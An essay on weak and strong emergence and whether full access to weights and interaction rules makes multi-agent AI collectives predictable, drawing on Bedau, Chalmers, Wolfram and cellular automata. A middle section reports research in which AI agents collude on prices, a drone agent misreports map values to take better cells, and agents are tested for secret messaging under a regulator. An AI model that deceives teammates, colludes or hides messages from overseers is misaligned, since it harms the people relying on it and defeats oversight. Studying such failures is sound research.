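# Weak emergence and the prediction of AI collectives by simulation

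## Weak emergence, strong emergence and the parts of an AI collective

Emergence is a relation between a whole and its parts in which the whole depends on the parts for everything it does, but behaves in ways that seem to belong to it alone. Tornadoes, ant colonies and economies are common examples. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence*, the term goes back to G. H. Lewes, who used it in 1875 for effects that nobody can calculate by adding up the separate causes. An object's weight is not emergent in this sense, because it is the sum of the weights of its pieces.

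An AI collective is a group of AI agents whose outputs become inputs to one another. The agents might be language models that split up a programming job, negotiate a price or post on a shared forum. Unlike ants or traders, each agent is a computer program that someone can copy and inspect completely. Suppose one person has the weights of every model (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any text) and knows all the rules for passing messages between agents. Whether that person can predict what the group will do depends a good deal on whether its behavior is weakly or strongly emergent.

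### Nominal, weak and strong

In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (2002) distinguishes three uses of the word "emergence". A property is nominally emergent if a whole can have it but its parts cannot. A cup of water is transparent and fluid, for example, while a single water molecule is neither. Even properties that are easy to derive from facts about the parts meet this definition. A circle has a shape and its points do not, but anyone who knows that the points all lie at the same distance from a centre can immediately derive that they form a circle. Similarly, only a group of agents can be unanimous, but if a developer has instructed every agent to answer "yes", the group's unanimity is easy to explain.

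Weak emergence adds a condition on how the whole can be derived from the parts. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) starts with a system that has small-scale states (the states of its parts), large-scale states made up of them, and a rule, the "microdynamic", that determines how the small-scale states change over time. A large-scale state is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation. Simulation here means applying the rule to the parts, then to the result, and so on up to the moment of interest. The alternative is a shortcut, such as the formula that gives a falling stone's height after three seconds without first calculating its height after one or two.

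Weakly emergent behaviour can therefore be derived, so there is nothing magical about it. Nor does the definition depend on human limits. Bedau holds that even a supercalculator many orders of magnitude faster than any person would have to go through the steps. If someone found a shortcut for some system, that would change which of its properties people believe are weakly emergent, but not which ones are. Some critics object to the phrase "only by simulation". *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, for example, questions the central role of derivation in an account that Bedau meant to be metaphysical.

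David Chalmers (2006), in *Strong and weak emergence*, defines a strongly emergent phenomenon as one that arises from a lower level, although truths about it are "not deducible even in principle from truths in the low-level domain" (quoted in Hansen (2021), *Strong Emergence and its Relation to Philosophy of Mind*). Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, found exactly one clear case, consciousness. Bedau defines strong emergence slightly differently, in terms of causal powers of the whole that do not reduce to those of the parts, and thinks that it plays no role in current science. Whether any behaviour of AI systems is strongly emergent is disputed. If some were, nobody could predict it from complete knowledge of the weights and the rules, however much computing power they had.

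"Weak emergence" has different meanings in the literature. Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the principles of the lower level, so the label depends on what the observer expects. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* use "weak" for any emergence compatible with physicalism, the thesis that physical facts fix all the others. Bedau's sense is the useful one for a forecaster because it concerns how much work a derivation takes, regardless of whether the result surprises the forecaster.

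### A glider in the Game of Life

The standard illustration is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a living cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. The rules involve no chance, and nothing outside the grid affects it.

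Five living cells in the arrangement on the left make a "glider":

```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
. O . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . O .   O . O .   . . O .   . O . .   . . O .
O O O .   . O O .   O . O .   . . O O   . . . O
. . . .   . O . .   . O O .   . O O .   . O O O
```

After four steps the original shape reappears one cell down and one to the right. No cell has moved, since cells only switch on and off in place. Gliding is a property of the pattern that no cell could have, so it is nominally emergent. It is not strongly emergent, because it follows from the rule and the starting cells. Chalmers counts gliders as weakly emergent because nobody would expect them from reading the rule.

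By Bedau's test, a lone glider's movement is not weakly emergent, because there is a short cut for predicting it. The glider moves one cell down and one to the right in the four steps above, so after four million steps it will be a million cells down and a million to the right, as long as nothing gets in its way. But as far as anyone can tell, simulation is needed to find out whether a random scatter of living cells will soon produce a glider. Bedau shows two such scatters. In one, a glider is emerging by step 26, while the other has produced none by step 115, and the starting positions give no hint of which is which. People also had to run the "R pentomino", another pattern of five cells, to find out whether it would ever stop growing. It throws off debris and gliders for 1,103 steps before it settles down.

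So the same rule on the same grid can produce both behaviour that one can project forever and behaviour that one can discover only by running the simulation. Emergence in Bedau's sense belongs to a particular outcome from a particular start, so it would be a mistake to call a whole system or collective of agents "emergent" without specifying the outcome and the start.

### How an agent produces a token

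In place of cells, an AI collective has language models, and each of their steps is far larger. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next one it takes in its context, meaning all the text in front of it: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, the results of any tools it has used. From the context and the weights it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, often more than a hundred thousand of them. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

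p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all candidates j, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. Say an agent has written "I suggest we meet on", and only three continuations score high enough to matter: Tuesday at 2, Thursday at 1 and Friday at 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They sharpen to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, and flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at a temperature of 2.

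The software then picks one token. Under greedy choice, it takes the token with the highest score, which here is always Tuesday. Under sampling, it lays the probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that range, and takes the token whose stretch contains the number. With the temperature at 1, a draw of 0.30 gives Tuesday and a draw of 0.80 gives Thursday. The software adds the chosen token to the context, and the model computes new scores for the next token, so an early draw changes the probabilities of all later tokens.

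An agent is a model inside a loop of this sort, together with software that passes it messages, carries out its tool requests and perhaps stores notes for later. In a collective, the text one agent writes goes into another's context.

### One rule for the whole collective

All of this fits into a single line:

s(t+1) = F(s(t), u(t), e(t))

The micro-state s(t) is the full record of the collective at one moment: every agent's context, stored memory and tool state, and whose turn it is. The symbol u(t) stands for the random draws made during the turn, and e(t) for whatever arrives from outside, such as a message from a user or a page from the web. The update rule F contains the weights of all the models, the temperature and sampling method, and the software that determines what each agent reads.

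In one example, two agents, A and B, have to agree on a day for a meeting. At the start, s(0) contains the same instruction in both contexts, two empty memories, the fact that B can consult a calendar, and a marker that A goes first. A receives no outside input during its turn, so e(0) is empty. The draws u(0) are random numbers, one for each token of A's message, and the number used to choose the weekday is 0.30. F runs A's model on A's context, produces a message proposing Tuesday, and copies the message into both contexts. The result is s(1), in which the marker points to B.

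In the second turn, B sends a request to the calendar, a program outside the collective. The calendar's answer, e(1), is that Tuesday is taken and every other day is free. With this answer in its context, B's model now gives Thursday a probability of 0.7 and Friday 0.3. The draw at that point in u(1) is 0.55, so B writes Thursday, and the group has chosen its day. In s(2), both contexts contain A's proposal and B's reply, but only B's contains the calendar's answer.

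Other values of the symbols would have changed the conversation. If the calendar had shown Tuesday free, B would presumably have accepted it, so a different e(1) would have changed the day. If A's draw had been 0.80, A would have proposed Thursday straight away and B would have agreed, which would have changed the conversation but not the day.

Bedau's definition applies to this case fairly directly. F corresponds to his microdynamic. His "external conditions" include the starting state, s(0), every influence that enters an open system, the series of e, and every accident in a partly random system, the series of u. Given all of these, F determines each later micro-state, and with it every fact about the group that consists in facts about the agents. The Game of Life is the special case in which u and e are empty. Bedau acknowledges that predicting open and partly random systems would require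 knowing every accident in advance, which is possible only "in principle".

### Four things one might predict

A claim that a collective is predictable has to specify what is being predicted, because a collective can be predictable in one respect but not in another. There are at least four things one might try to predict.

The most demanding thing to predict is the exact transcript, with every token from every agent. For the two agents above, this requires knowing the 0.30, the 0.55, all the other draws and the calendar entry. One wrong number could change the text that follows.

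A forecaster who cannot know the draws may still know how they are distributed, and can then estimate the probability of each outcome. Assume that the calendar is as described and that B accepts any free day A proposes. The meeting then falls on Thursday if A proposes it at once (0.24), or if A proposes Tuesday and B counters with Thursday (0.67 × 0.7), for a total probability of 0.71. The probability of Friday is 0.29. This sum is easy because it involves only two choices, but a message of a hundred tokens with just two plausible candidates for each would have 2^100 branches, about 10^30, which is too many to add up one at a time. The usual solution is to run the system many times and count the outcomes. Bedau does the same with gliders and finds that, over enough random starting positions, the share that quickly yield a glider follows a statistical law, although each single case remains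 as hard to foresee as before.

A group outcome is a coarse fact about the whole collective, such as which option it chooses or how far a message spreads. Many transcripts can end in the same outcome, as in the example of the two routes to Thursday, so the outcome may be predictable even when the transcript is not. Bedau illustrates this with two automata. In the first, Conway's rule is changed so that a living cell survives only with exactly three living neighbours, and every starting pattern soon shrinks to a few isolated shapes that stay still or blink. In the second, cells are born, and survive, with exactly two living neighbours, and a churning mass of living and dead cells spreads across the grid from nearly any start. After watching a few runs, a person can predict either result, but finding out which shapes remain, or what the mass looks like at step 500, still takes a simulation.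 Bedau counts even the coarse results as weakly emergent, because people learned them by watching runs and did not deduce them from the rule. Conway's own rule does not allow such easy predictions, since flipping one cell can change what happens to the entire grid. The definition of an AI collective does not determine which of these automata it resembles, and the same collective may resemble one of them for some outcomes and another for the rest.

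It is also hard to predict whether any agent will ever do something rare, such as delete the shared database or pass on a password. Part of the difficulty is that "ever" sets no time limit. Patterns in the Game of Life can act as logic gates, and Conway proved that one can build a general-purpose computer out of them, so, as Bedau points out, no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. That result doesn't apply to a collective that runs for a fixed number of turns, but a test can still easily miss a rare event by chance. If an event has a probability of one in ten thousand per turn, and the turns are independent, a test of 1,000 turns will miss it about nine times in ten, even though it is almost certain to occur over 100,000 turns.

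## Whether full access makes a collective predictable in principle

Someone who has the weights of every model and knows every interaction rule seems to have everything that determines what the group does. Written out, the argument from access runs as follows:

1. A model's weights and sampling settings fix the probability of each possible next token, given the context.
2. The interaction rules fix which text enters which agent's context, when each agent acts, and how its tools respond.
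3. The forecaster knows the starting micro-state and everything that arrives from outside.
4. So the update rule, together with the probabilities of the random draws, fixes the probability of every later micro-state.
5. A group outcome is a fact about the micro-state, such as the same weekday appearing in every agent's last message.
6. So the probability of every group outcome follows from the weights, the rules, the start and the inputs.

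The fourth step is a calculation that the forecaster repeats once per turn:

P(s(t+1) = s′) = Σ P(s(t) = s) · K(s, s′)

The sum runs over all micro-states s. K(s, s′) is the total probability of the draws that make the update rule change s into s′, given the outside input at that turn. The forecaster starts with a probability of 1 for s(0) and, at the end, adds up the probabilities of the micro-states in which, say, the group has chosen Thursday. The 0.71 for the two agents with the calendar came from a sum of this kind with very few terms.

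Unknown draws do not weaken this argument, because its conclusion is about probabilities. A stronger version, which adds to premise 3 that the forecaster knows every draw and concludes that the exact transcript follows, does fail when draws are unknown. Unknown inputs undermine premise 3 itself, because a forecaster who does not know what users will write can only say what the group would do in response to each possible message. Limited computation leaves all six statements true, but it undermines a further assumption, easily made without noticing, that someone can work out in time whatever follows from the premises.

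*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines such systems in nearly the same way. Each agent has a policy, which turns the history it has seen into probabilities over actions, and a transition function turns the current state and all the agents' actions into probabilities over next states. Agents can also learn between tasks. If an agent learns only from what is in its context, the argument needs no change. If its developer retrains it along the way, its weights become part of the micro-state and the training procedure part of the update rule.

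### What one model's weights leave out

Premise 1 is why some people are optimistic about AI. In the 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope pointed out that nobody can read the state of every synapse in a human brain, or rerun the brain on a question it has already heard. Developers can do both with a neural network, and can also calculate how to change each weight to get a better response. Critics answered that people can read the numbers without understanding what they do.

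That reply weakens the case for control more than the case for prediction. A forecaster can find out how a model will respond to a certain message by running the model on it, without understanding its weights. Understanding matters more for messages that nobody has tried, since a forecaster can't tell from reading billions of weights which odd context will make the model misbehave.

The essay was mainly about individual systems. Collectives raise another objection, that the group's behaviour is not written in any single model's weights. The meeting example shows this is true, since the 0.71 probability of a Thursday meeting is in neither A's weights nor B's. Suppose B's developer swaps in a model that counters with Thursday 20% of the time instead of 70%, and otherwise with Friday. A's chances of proposing Thursday or Tuesday stay the same, but the probability of a Thursday meeting falls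 to 0.24 + 0.67 × 0.2, or about 0.37.

So inspecting one model is not enough. But the 0.37 came from the two models, the rule that A speaks first, and the calendar. The forecaster in the argument from access has all of these, so the objection does not show that the whole set of models and rules is insufficient. It makes no difference if the agents are copies of a single model, because the forecaster would have all the group's weights in one file but would still need to know who reads whose messages.

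*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) makes a related complaint that lists of multi-agent risks include outcomes such as collusion or herding without identifying which interaction rules, information structures or mixtures of agents are sufficient to produce them. The paper calls for research that links the behaviour of groups to the "micro-specifications" that generate it, which presupposes that such a link exists.

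### What strong emergence would require

A group outcome would escape the argument only if it did not follow even from all the models and rules together. The philosopher C. D. Broad proposed a test for this in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A whole's characteristic properties are emergent if nobody could deduce them, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of how its parts behave in isolation or in other arrangements. Broad thought that the same property still appears whenever the same parts stand in the same arrangement. But the law connecting them is "unique and ultimate", so people can learn it only by observing the whole, and no deeper law explains it.

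On Broad's view, a part might do something in one whole that nobody could have predicted from its behaviour elsewhere. It is hard to see how a language model could do this, because the rest of the group can affect it only through its context. If an experimenter pastes the same context into a copy of the model that runs alone with the same settings, the copy computes the same scores. (Rounding in the hardware can change them slightly, but then the rounding also belongs in the update rule.) Complete knowledge of the model in isolation therefore includes what it would do in any group it could join, and the rest of the deduction is copying text from one context to another.

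Chalmers's test allows deduction from every truth about the lower level, whereas Broad's allows deduction only from knowledge of how the parts behave outside the whole in question. Anything one can deduce from the facts Broad allows can also be deduced from those Chalmers allows, so a collective that is not emergent by Broad's test is not strongly emergent by Chalmers's.

The encyclopedia describes another way to distinguish weak from strong emergence, which it attributes to Chalmers among others. In weak emergence, the lower-level facts make the higher-level fact absolutely necessary, while in strong emergence they do so only with the help of an extra law of nature. Two collectives identical in every message, memory and tool state could not differ in whether they had settled on Thursday, because settling on Thursday consists in the agents having written certain things. Consciousness, which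 Chalmers considers the one clear case of strong emergence, might be different. But even if a collective were conscious and nobody could deduce this from its micro-states, that alone would not make its messages impossible to derive.

An experimenter would have evidence of strongly emergent behaviour if they recorded the weights, rules, starting state, inputs and random draws of a run, applied the update rule to them, and got a different transcript. This would count only if no hardware fault, rounding error or gap in the records accounted for the difference. The group would then seem to have a power over its members that did not come from the members or their rules, which is roughly what most defenders of strong emergence mean.

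### Schmickl's argument from the Game of Life

Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, argues that strong emergence is much less exotic than this, and that even the Game of Life is a good candidate for it. His example is the long-run share of cells that are alive. He randomly filled a grid of 201 by 201 cells at starting densities from 0 to 100%, and ran each density 30 times for 5,000 steps. The great majority of runs that started with between about 7% and 70% of cells alive ended with about 2.9% alive.

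Schmickl then tried to get this number from the rule without running it. If living cells have four or more living neighbours on average, most of them die and the density falls, while at an average of three per cell, births push it up. By this reasoning, the density should settle at about 3.5 living neighbours out of eight, or 43.75%, which is 15 times too high. He also sketched a model that divides the grid into empty, frozen and active areas, but he saw no way to get seven of the ten numbers it needs from the rule. A standard equation from population biology fitted the data well, but he had taken its parameters from the runs.

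The quick estimate does much better for three similar rules, the second of which is the churning automaton that Bedau used as an example of easy prediction:

| Rule | Estimated density | Median density after 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Conway's rule | 43.75% | about 2.9% |
| Birth with 3 or 4 living neighbours, survival with 2 or 3 | 56.25% | 50.7% |
| Birth with 2, survival with 2 | 31.25% | 27.1% |
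| Birth with 4, survival with 1 to 4 | 56.25% | 48.0% |

Schmickl attributes the failure to a feedback loop. The cells form patterns, the patterns divide the grid into areas of different density, and the local density determines what the cells do next. Since pattern formation is weakly emergent, he concludes that weak emergence can drive strong emergence. He grants that this is not definitive proof, but thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who calls a property weakly emergent.

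However, one failed attempt to derive the density from the rule does not show that no derivation exists. His estimate gives every cell the average number of neighbours, which ignores patterns. Allowing for chance doesn't help much. If each neighbour is alive with probability p, independently of the others, the share of living cells at the next step is 28p³(1 − p)⁵(3 − p), which has a stable equilibrium at about 37%. Both calculations leave out the clustering of living cells, so their failure refutes the assumption that the cells are well mixed.

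The simulation Schmickl used to find the 2.9% is itself a derivation that keeps track of the clusters. He applied the rule to every cell 5,000 times. The grid is finite and the rule involves no chance, so the average density over all possible starting patterns is a definite number that follows from the rule, even though nobody could run all the patterns. Schmickl does not count this because, by his definition, a property is weakly emergent only if a model can predict it from the rule without simulation. Bedau's definition is almost the opposite, since it says a property is weakly emergent if deriving it requires simulation. If the density can be derived only by simulation, Schmickl's example of strong emergence is a good example of weak emergence in Bedau's sense.

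The history of emergentism is also a reason not to conclude too much from failed derivations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broad's view lost popularity soon after 1925, as quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry connected levels of nature that had seemed separate. Schmickl's results still give forecasters reason to be cautious. An estimate that is nearly right for three rules is far off for a closely related one, and he could not identify the feature of Conway's rule that makes the difference.

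### Group failures among language models

AI researchers have made similar claims about irreducibility. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang et al., International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) describes failures in its abstract that "cannot be reduced to individual agents". The longer version defines emergent risks as collective failures that arise from interaction and that nobody can predict from any single agent in isolation. It covers 15 risks, mostly with three to ten runs per condition, and the researchers chose a measurable sign of failure for each. Secret messaging while a regulator was watching did not occur in any of ten runs. The other risks did occur, some of them very reliably.

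In one experiment, a chain of five agents planned a patient's treatment. The second agent recommended the plan that follows clinical guidelines. The third played a senior doctor with strong biases and recommended a worse plan. The fourth checked for errors, and the fifth wrote the final version. The chain chose the correct plan in all ten runs when the last two agents had no information about the doctor's standing, but chose the wrong plan in all ten when their instructions emphasized the doctor's experience and included a caveat that authorities can be wrong.

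Chance cannot explain a result like that, but the group may not be needed to explain it. Huang and colleagues say that they varied only features of the interaction and kept the prompts fixed, but in this experiment they varied a passage in the instructions of two agents. An experimenter could show the fifth agent, on its own, a transcript of the earlier messages with and without that passage. If its choice switched in the same way, the failure would be predictable from a single agent, provided the experimenter knew which context to try.

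The same doubt applies to an experiment on ambiguous requests. GPT-4o on its own always asked the user what they meant. As part of a system for booking travel or trading shares, it never asked, in four scenarios with three runs each. Huang and colleagues conclude that a pipeline of agents suppresses the model's ability to seek clarification. But the first agent in the pipeline, which reads the user's message before any other agent has written anything, also never asked. Its instructions alone may explain this.

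In another experiment, only one of two drones could see the map, and it had to tell the other the values of the cells to be explored. It was told to maximize the team's score first and its own second. It misreported 72 of 128 values, often presenting a 2 as a 1 or the reverse, so that the other drone left the better cells to it. This harmed the group, but the misreporting was the behavior of one agent in a situation that a tester could describe to it.

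Interaction plays a larger part in the experiment on prices. Three sellers, each with a cost of 10 per item, post a price and a short message in every round, and the one with the lowest price makes the sale. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusion if prices rose over the ten rounds or stayed high. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the sellers were also advised to value long-term returns, and in three of five when they were given a patient, reward-seeking persona as well. Each seller reacts to what the others have just posted, so testing one seller on its opening price would reveal little. The effect of the persona is uncertain, because even if it had none, the three collusive runs among the ten in the last two conditions would all fall in the persona group about one time in twelve.

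Other results show that a collective's behavior can depend heavily on the individual models. In a simulated warehouse, one agent fetches items and a faster one packs them, and the packer loses points while it waits. The agents cannot send each other messages. Under the same rules, the packer started fetching items itself in nine of ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but never with GPT-4o mini.

None of this is evidence of strong emergence. To test for that, the experimenters would have needed to compare the groups' behavior with a prediction from all the weights and rules, but OpenAI and Google do not publish the weights of GPT-4o and Gemini. A system that consists of a policy for each agent and a transition function also, by definition, meets the first two premises of the argument from access. The claim that failures "cannot be reduced to individual agents" is defensible if it means that facts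 about the agents taken one at a time are not enough to account for the failures. Read this way, it supports Huang and colleagues' practical conclusion that developers should add safeguards to the interaction, such as audits and rules against collusion, as well as to the agents.

### Which sense of emergence the evidence supports

Some of the disagreement comes from careless use of the word "emergent". In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, a position paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour in groups of language models. Only a few defined clear metrics for it. In most, researchers let the agents interact and then described whatever seemed most notable. La Malfa and colleagues ask whether such behaviour is emergent at all, or simply what powerful general-purpose models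 do.

They also acknowledge the counterargument that biologists and economists often study emergence by observation, as with flocks of birds and market crashes. Observation is a reasonable way to discover what groups do, but it does not support the claim that a behaviour is irreducible, because watching a behaviour occur does not show that nobody could have derived it. Huang and colleagues meet the demand for metrics by measuring each failure, but they do not measure whether the failure was predictable from single agents.

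La Malfa and colleagues propose two kinds of emergence. In the first, the behaviour relates to goals the agents already have, as when an agent that is supposed to maximize productivity finds a way to cheat on the measure. In the second, a new goal arises spontaneously. They believe these correspond respectively to Chalmers's weak emergence, which can be derived from the underlying system, and strong emergence, which requires new laws or assumptions. The second match is doubtful. A new goal that spread through a group of agents would be surprising and perhaps dangerous, but it would still result from the models' weights and the messages they exchanged, without any new law.

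Several of the group behaviours in this literature are only nominally emergent. La Malfa and colleagues observe that many systems of language models amount to a majority vote. If three models answer independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right with a probability of 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4%. Only a group can have a majority, but the formula gives the majority's accuracy without a simulation. The overload in an experiment by Huang and colleagues is similar. Five agents share a server with a capacity of 20 units, and no agent can ask for more than 8, so none can overload the server alone. If all five ask for 8, the total is 40, and the throttling rule cuts each agent's share to 8 × (20/40)², or 2 units. The agents' requests are harder to predict, but once they are known, the overload can be calculated in one line of arithmetic.

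The price experiment is a better candidate for weak emergence in Bedau's sense, because each price depends on the ones before it, and the same instructions led to rising prices in some runs and falling prices in others. But running the sellers for ten rounds shows only that simulation is one way to find out what they do. To establish weak emergence, someone would also have to show that no shorter calculation gives the same probabilities.

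## Computational irreducibility and the search for shortcuts

In 1985 the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that many systems allow no calculation shorter than a simulation, and he developed the idea in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). A system is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its later states with substantially less work than it takes to compute all the states before them. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) reports that Wolfram conjectured that most systems are computationally irreducible.

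If an AI collective is irreducible, the argument from access is still sound, but the only way to use the weights and rules is to run the agents. It is hard to tell from a system's rules whether it has a shortcut, even for systems far simpler than a language model.

### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Wolfram studied automata that consist of a single row of cells, each black or white. A cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns black or white to each combination, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255 by reading each rule's eight results as a binary number.

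Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. Rule 30 is only slightly more complicated. If the left neighbour is white, the cell turns black when it or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, the cell turns black only when it and its right neighbour are both white. From a single black cell, the two rules produce these rows:

```
          Rule 90              Rule 30
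step 0    . . . . O . . . .    . . . . O . . . .
step 1    . . . O . O . . .    . . . O O O . . .
step 2    . . O . . . O . .    . . O O . . O . .
step 3    . O . O . O . O .    . O O . O O O O .
step 4    O . . . . . . . O    O O . . O . . . O
```

Rule 90 has a shortcut from Pascal's triangle. Each number in the triangle is the sum of the two above it, so it is odd only if exactly one of those two is odd. Rule 90 is the same rule with "black" in place of "odd". The triangle's fourth row, counting from zero, is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, and only the two ends are odd, just as only the two ends are black at step 4. In general, the cell at position 2k − t, counted from the starting cell with negative numbers to the left, is black after t steps exactly when the binomial coefficient C(t, k) is odd. The cells between these positions are white.

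Édouard Lucas proved in the nineteenth century that C(t, k) is odd exactly when the binary form of t has a 1 in every position where the binary form of k does, so there is no need to calculate these enormous numbers either. One million is 11110100001001000000 in binary. It has seven 1s, so 2^7 values of k meet the condition, and exactly 128 cells are black after a million steps. The value k = 64 meets it, so the cell 999,872 places to the left of the start is black. The value k = 65 does not, so the cell 999,870 places to the left is white.

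The method works for any starting row, because the patterns from separate black cells overlap, and two blacks in the same place cancel out. A cell's colour after a million steps therefore depends on just 128 cells of the starting row. Finding the same colour by applying the rule at each step would take about a trillion cell updates.

Under Rule 30, the patterns do not overlap in this way. One black cell gives three in the next row, so if the method worked, two adjacent black cells would give black, white, white, black. They actually give black, black, white, black. In *Explaining Emergence*, Zwirn (2023) describes the rule's behaviour as seemingly random and says there appears to be no direct way to reach the state at step n. Some cells are still easy to predict. The rule always turns the outermost cell on each side black, so those two will be black after a million steps. Nobody has found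 a similar shortcut for the cells in the middle.

### Defining a shortcut

No one has found a shortcut for Rule 30, but that does not prove that none exists, and a proof would need an exact definition of a shortcut. Wolfram's original idea was that the only way to know step n is to go through all the previous steps. This requirement is too easy to evade, because a program could compute every row with black and white exchanged, then exchange them back at the end. Strictly speaking, it would avoid the intermediate rows, but it would save no work.

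Zwirn and Delahaye's definition treats such a program as following the same path. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) refined this definition. Let f(n) be the state after n steps, written as a number, and let T(n) be the number of operations the fastest program needs to compute it. An enumerating program writes out f(1), f(2) and so on, up to f(n). An approximation of an enumerating program may write out other results instead, as long as a helper program can turn the ith result into f(i) in about T(i)/i operations. This is the average work per step, so the helper can translate a result but can't do a large part of the computation. For an automaton whose row grows with each step, T(n) might be around n², which leaves the helper about n operations, enough to read one row and write another.

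The function f is strongly irreducible if every program that computes it works by way of such an approximation, for every n. It is irreducible if this holds for infinitely many n. Zwirn added the weaker version to cover functions that are hard to compute for only some n. For example, if a function equals 1 at every even n and matches a strongly irreducible function at every odd n, half of its values are trivial, but it would be strange to call it reducible.

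The definition combines a claim about speed with a claim about the path. Powers of three meet neither condition. A program can reach 3^16 by squaring four times, through 9, 81 and 6,561, and so skip most of the powers in between. Factorials are less clear. Computing n! seems to take about n multiplications, but they can be done in any order. For 6!, a program can multiply 3 by 6 and 4 by 5, then 18 by 20, and finally 360 by 2, without computing 4! or 5!, so it follows a different path even if it saves no time.

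Zwirn proves that if a function is strongly irreducible, no program can compute it faster than the best enumerating program by more than a constant factor. That factor matters in practice, because the result doesn't rule out a program that is a thousand times faster at every n.

Whether any function meets the definition of irreducibility is still an open mathematical problem. Zwirn suggests several candidates. One uses a numbered list of starting patterns for the Game of Life and defines f(n) as the number of the first n patterns that still have living cells after n steps. It is hard to imagine how anyone could count them without running each pattern, but a proof is "currently out of reach".

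### What universality proves about Rule 110

Mathematicians know more about Rule 110. Under this rule, a cell turns white if it and its two neighbors are all white or all black, or if only the left neighbor is black. Otherwise it turns black. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, describe "particles" that travel across a regular background and interact when they meet. These interactions make the rule universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can. It is therefore undecidable, as in the Game of Life, whether a pattern will ever settle down, meaning that no algorithm gives the correct answer for every starting row.

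People disagree about whether this makes Rule 110 irreducible. In 2004 Israeli and Goldenfeld called it the only elementary automaton proven irreducible. In the later paper they admit that the usual definition is loose, because it is not always clear how to compare running times on different machines. "For lack of a better choice", they treat irreducibility and undecidability as the same thing. By Zwirn's definition, Rule 110 has yet to be shown to be irreducible.

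The two properties do not always occur together. Undecidability concerns questions without a time limit, asked about all starting rows at once. The colour of a cell at step 1,000 is always decidable, because anyone can run the rule for 1,000 steps. Irreducibility concerns whether the colour can be found with less work. A universal automaton also has many starting rows whose future is easy to predict. For example, a completely white row stays white forever under Rule 110, and we can know this without running the rule.

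### The dispute over "only by simulation"

Bedau's definition of weak emergence has a similar problem, because it depends on distinguishing simulation from other kinds of derivation. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* cites Baker (2010), who also takes simulation to mean applying the rule step by step. Critics have objected that even the standard examples do not fit this distinction neatly.

The R pentomino, a five-cell pattern, settles down after 1,103 steps. Someone who runs it on a computer does not update every cell, because the grid is infinite and dead cells far from any living ones will stay dead. At step 1,103 the person stops simulating and reasons that the pattern will never grow again, because the remaining pieces only stay still, blink or glide away. A simulation that ends at some step could not establish this alone, since the conclusion covers all future steps. Bedau could reply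 that the simulation was still indispensable, because without it nobody would have known which pieces remained. With that reply, the pattern still counts as weakly emergent, but the definition has to say "only with the help of simulation".

Another objection is that a person can derive the result without a simulation, from the premises that this pattern is an R pentomino and that R pentominoes stop growing. The obvious reply is that somebody had to run the pattern to learn the second premise. But it would be hard to exclude all premises taken from others, since people who build simulations also rely on assumptions they have not checked, and on some they know to be false.

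Whether a program counts as a shortcut also depends on how the system is divided into parts and steps. A model of a market may treat each investor as a part, while a model of an investor may treat each neuron as one. In an AI collective, the steps could be tokens, messages or rounds. A program that produced an agent's whole message without choosing its tokens one by one would skip steps if the steps are tokens, but not if they are messages. The software records what each agent reads and writes, which gives forecasters a natural starting point that economists lack.

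One response is to treat weak emergence as a matter of degree. Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, credits Paul Hovda with the most precise definition he knows of amounts of weak emergence. Hovda (2008) measures how much simulation a person needs to derive a fact. By this measure, a lone glider would rank low, because four steps are enough to show that it repeats, and the R pentomino would rank much higher. The amount may depend on which other forms of reasoning are allowed, and Bedau takes no position on how best to measure it. But an amount is more useful than a yes-or-no answer to someone deciding whether a forecast would take too much computation.

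### The world or the observer

Bedau's paper is mainly a reply to people who think weak emergence exists only in the mind. He considers three reasons they might give: that it lacks the irreducible causal powers of genuine emergence, that people call something emergent only because they don't know the simpler explanation, and that an explanation is complicated only by human standards. He answers that the complexity lies in the network of causes itself. Any agent without magical abilities such as infinite storage would have to "crawl the causal web" from one local interaction to the next to explain a weakly emergent pattern.

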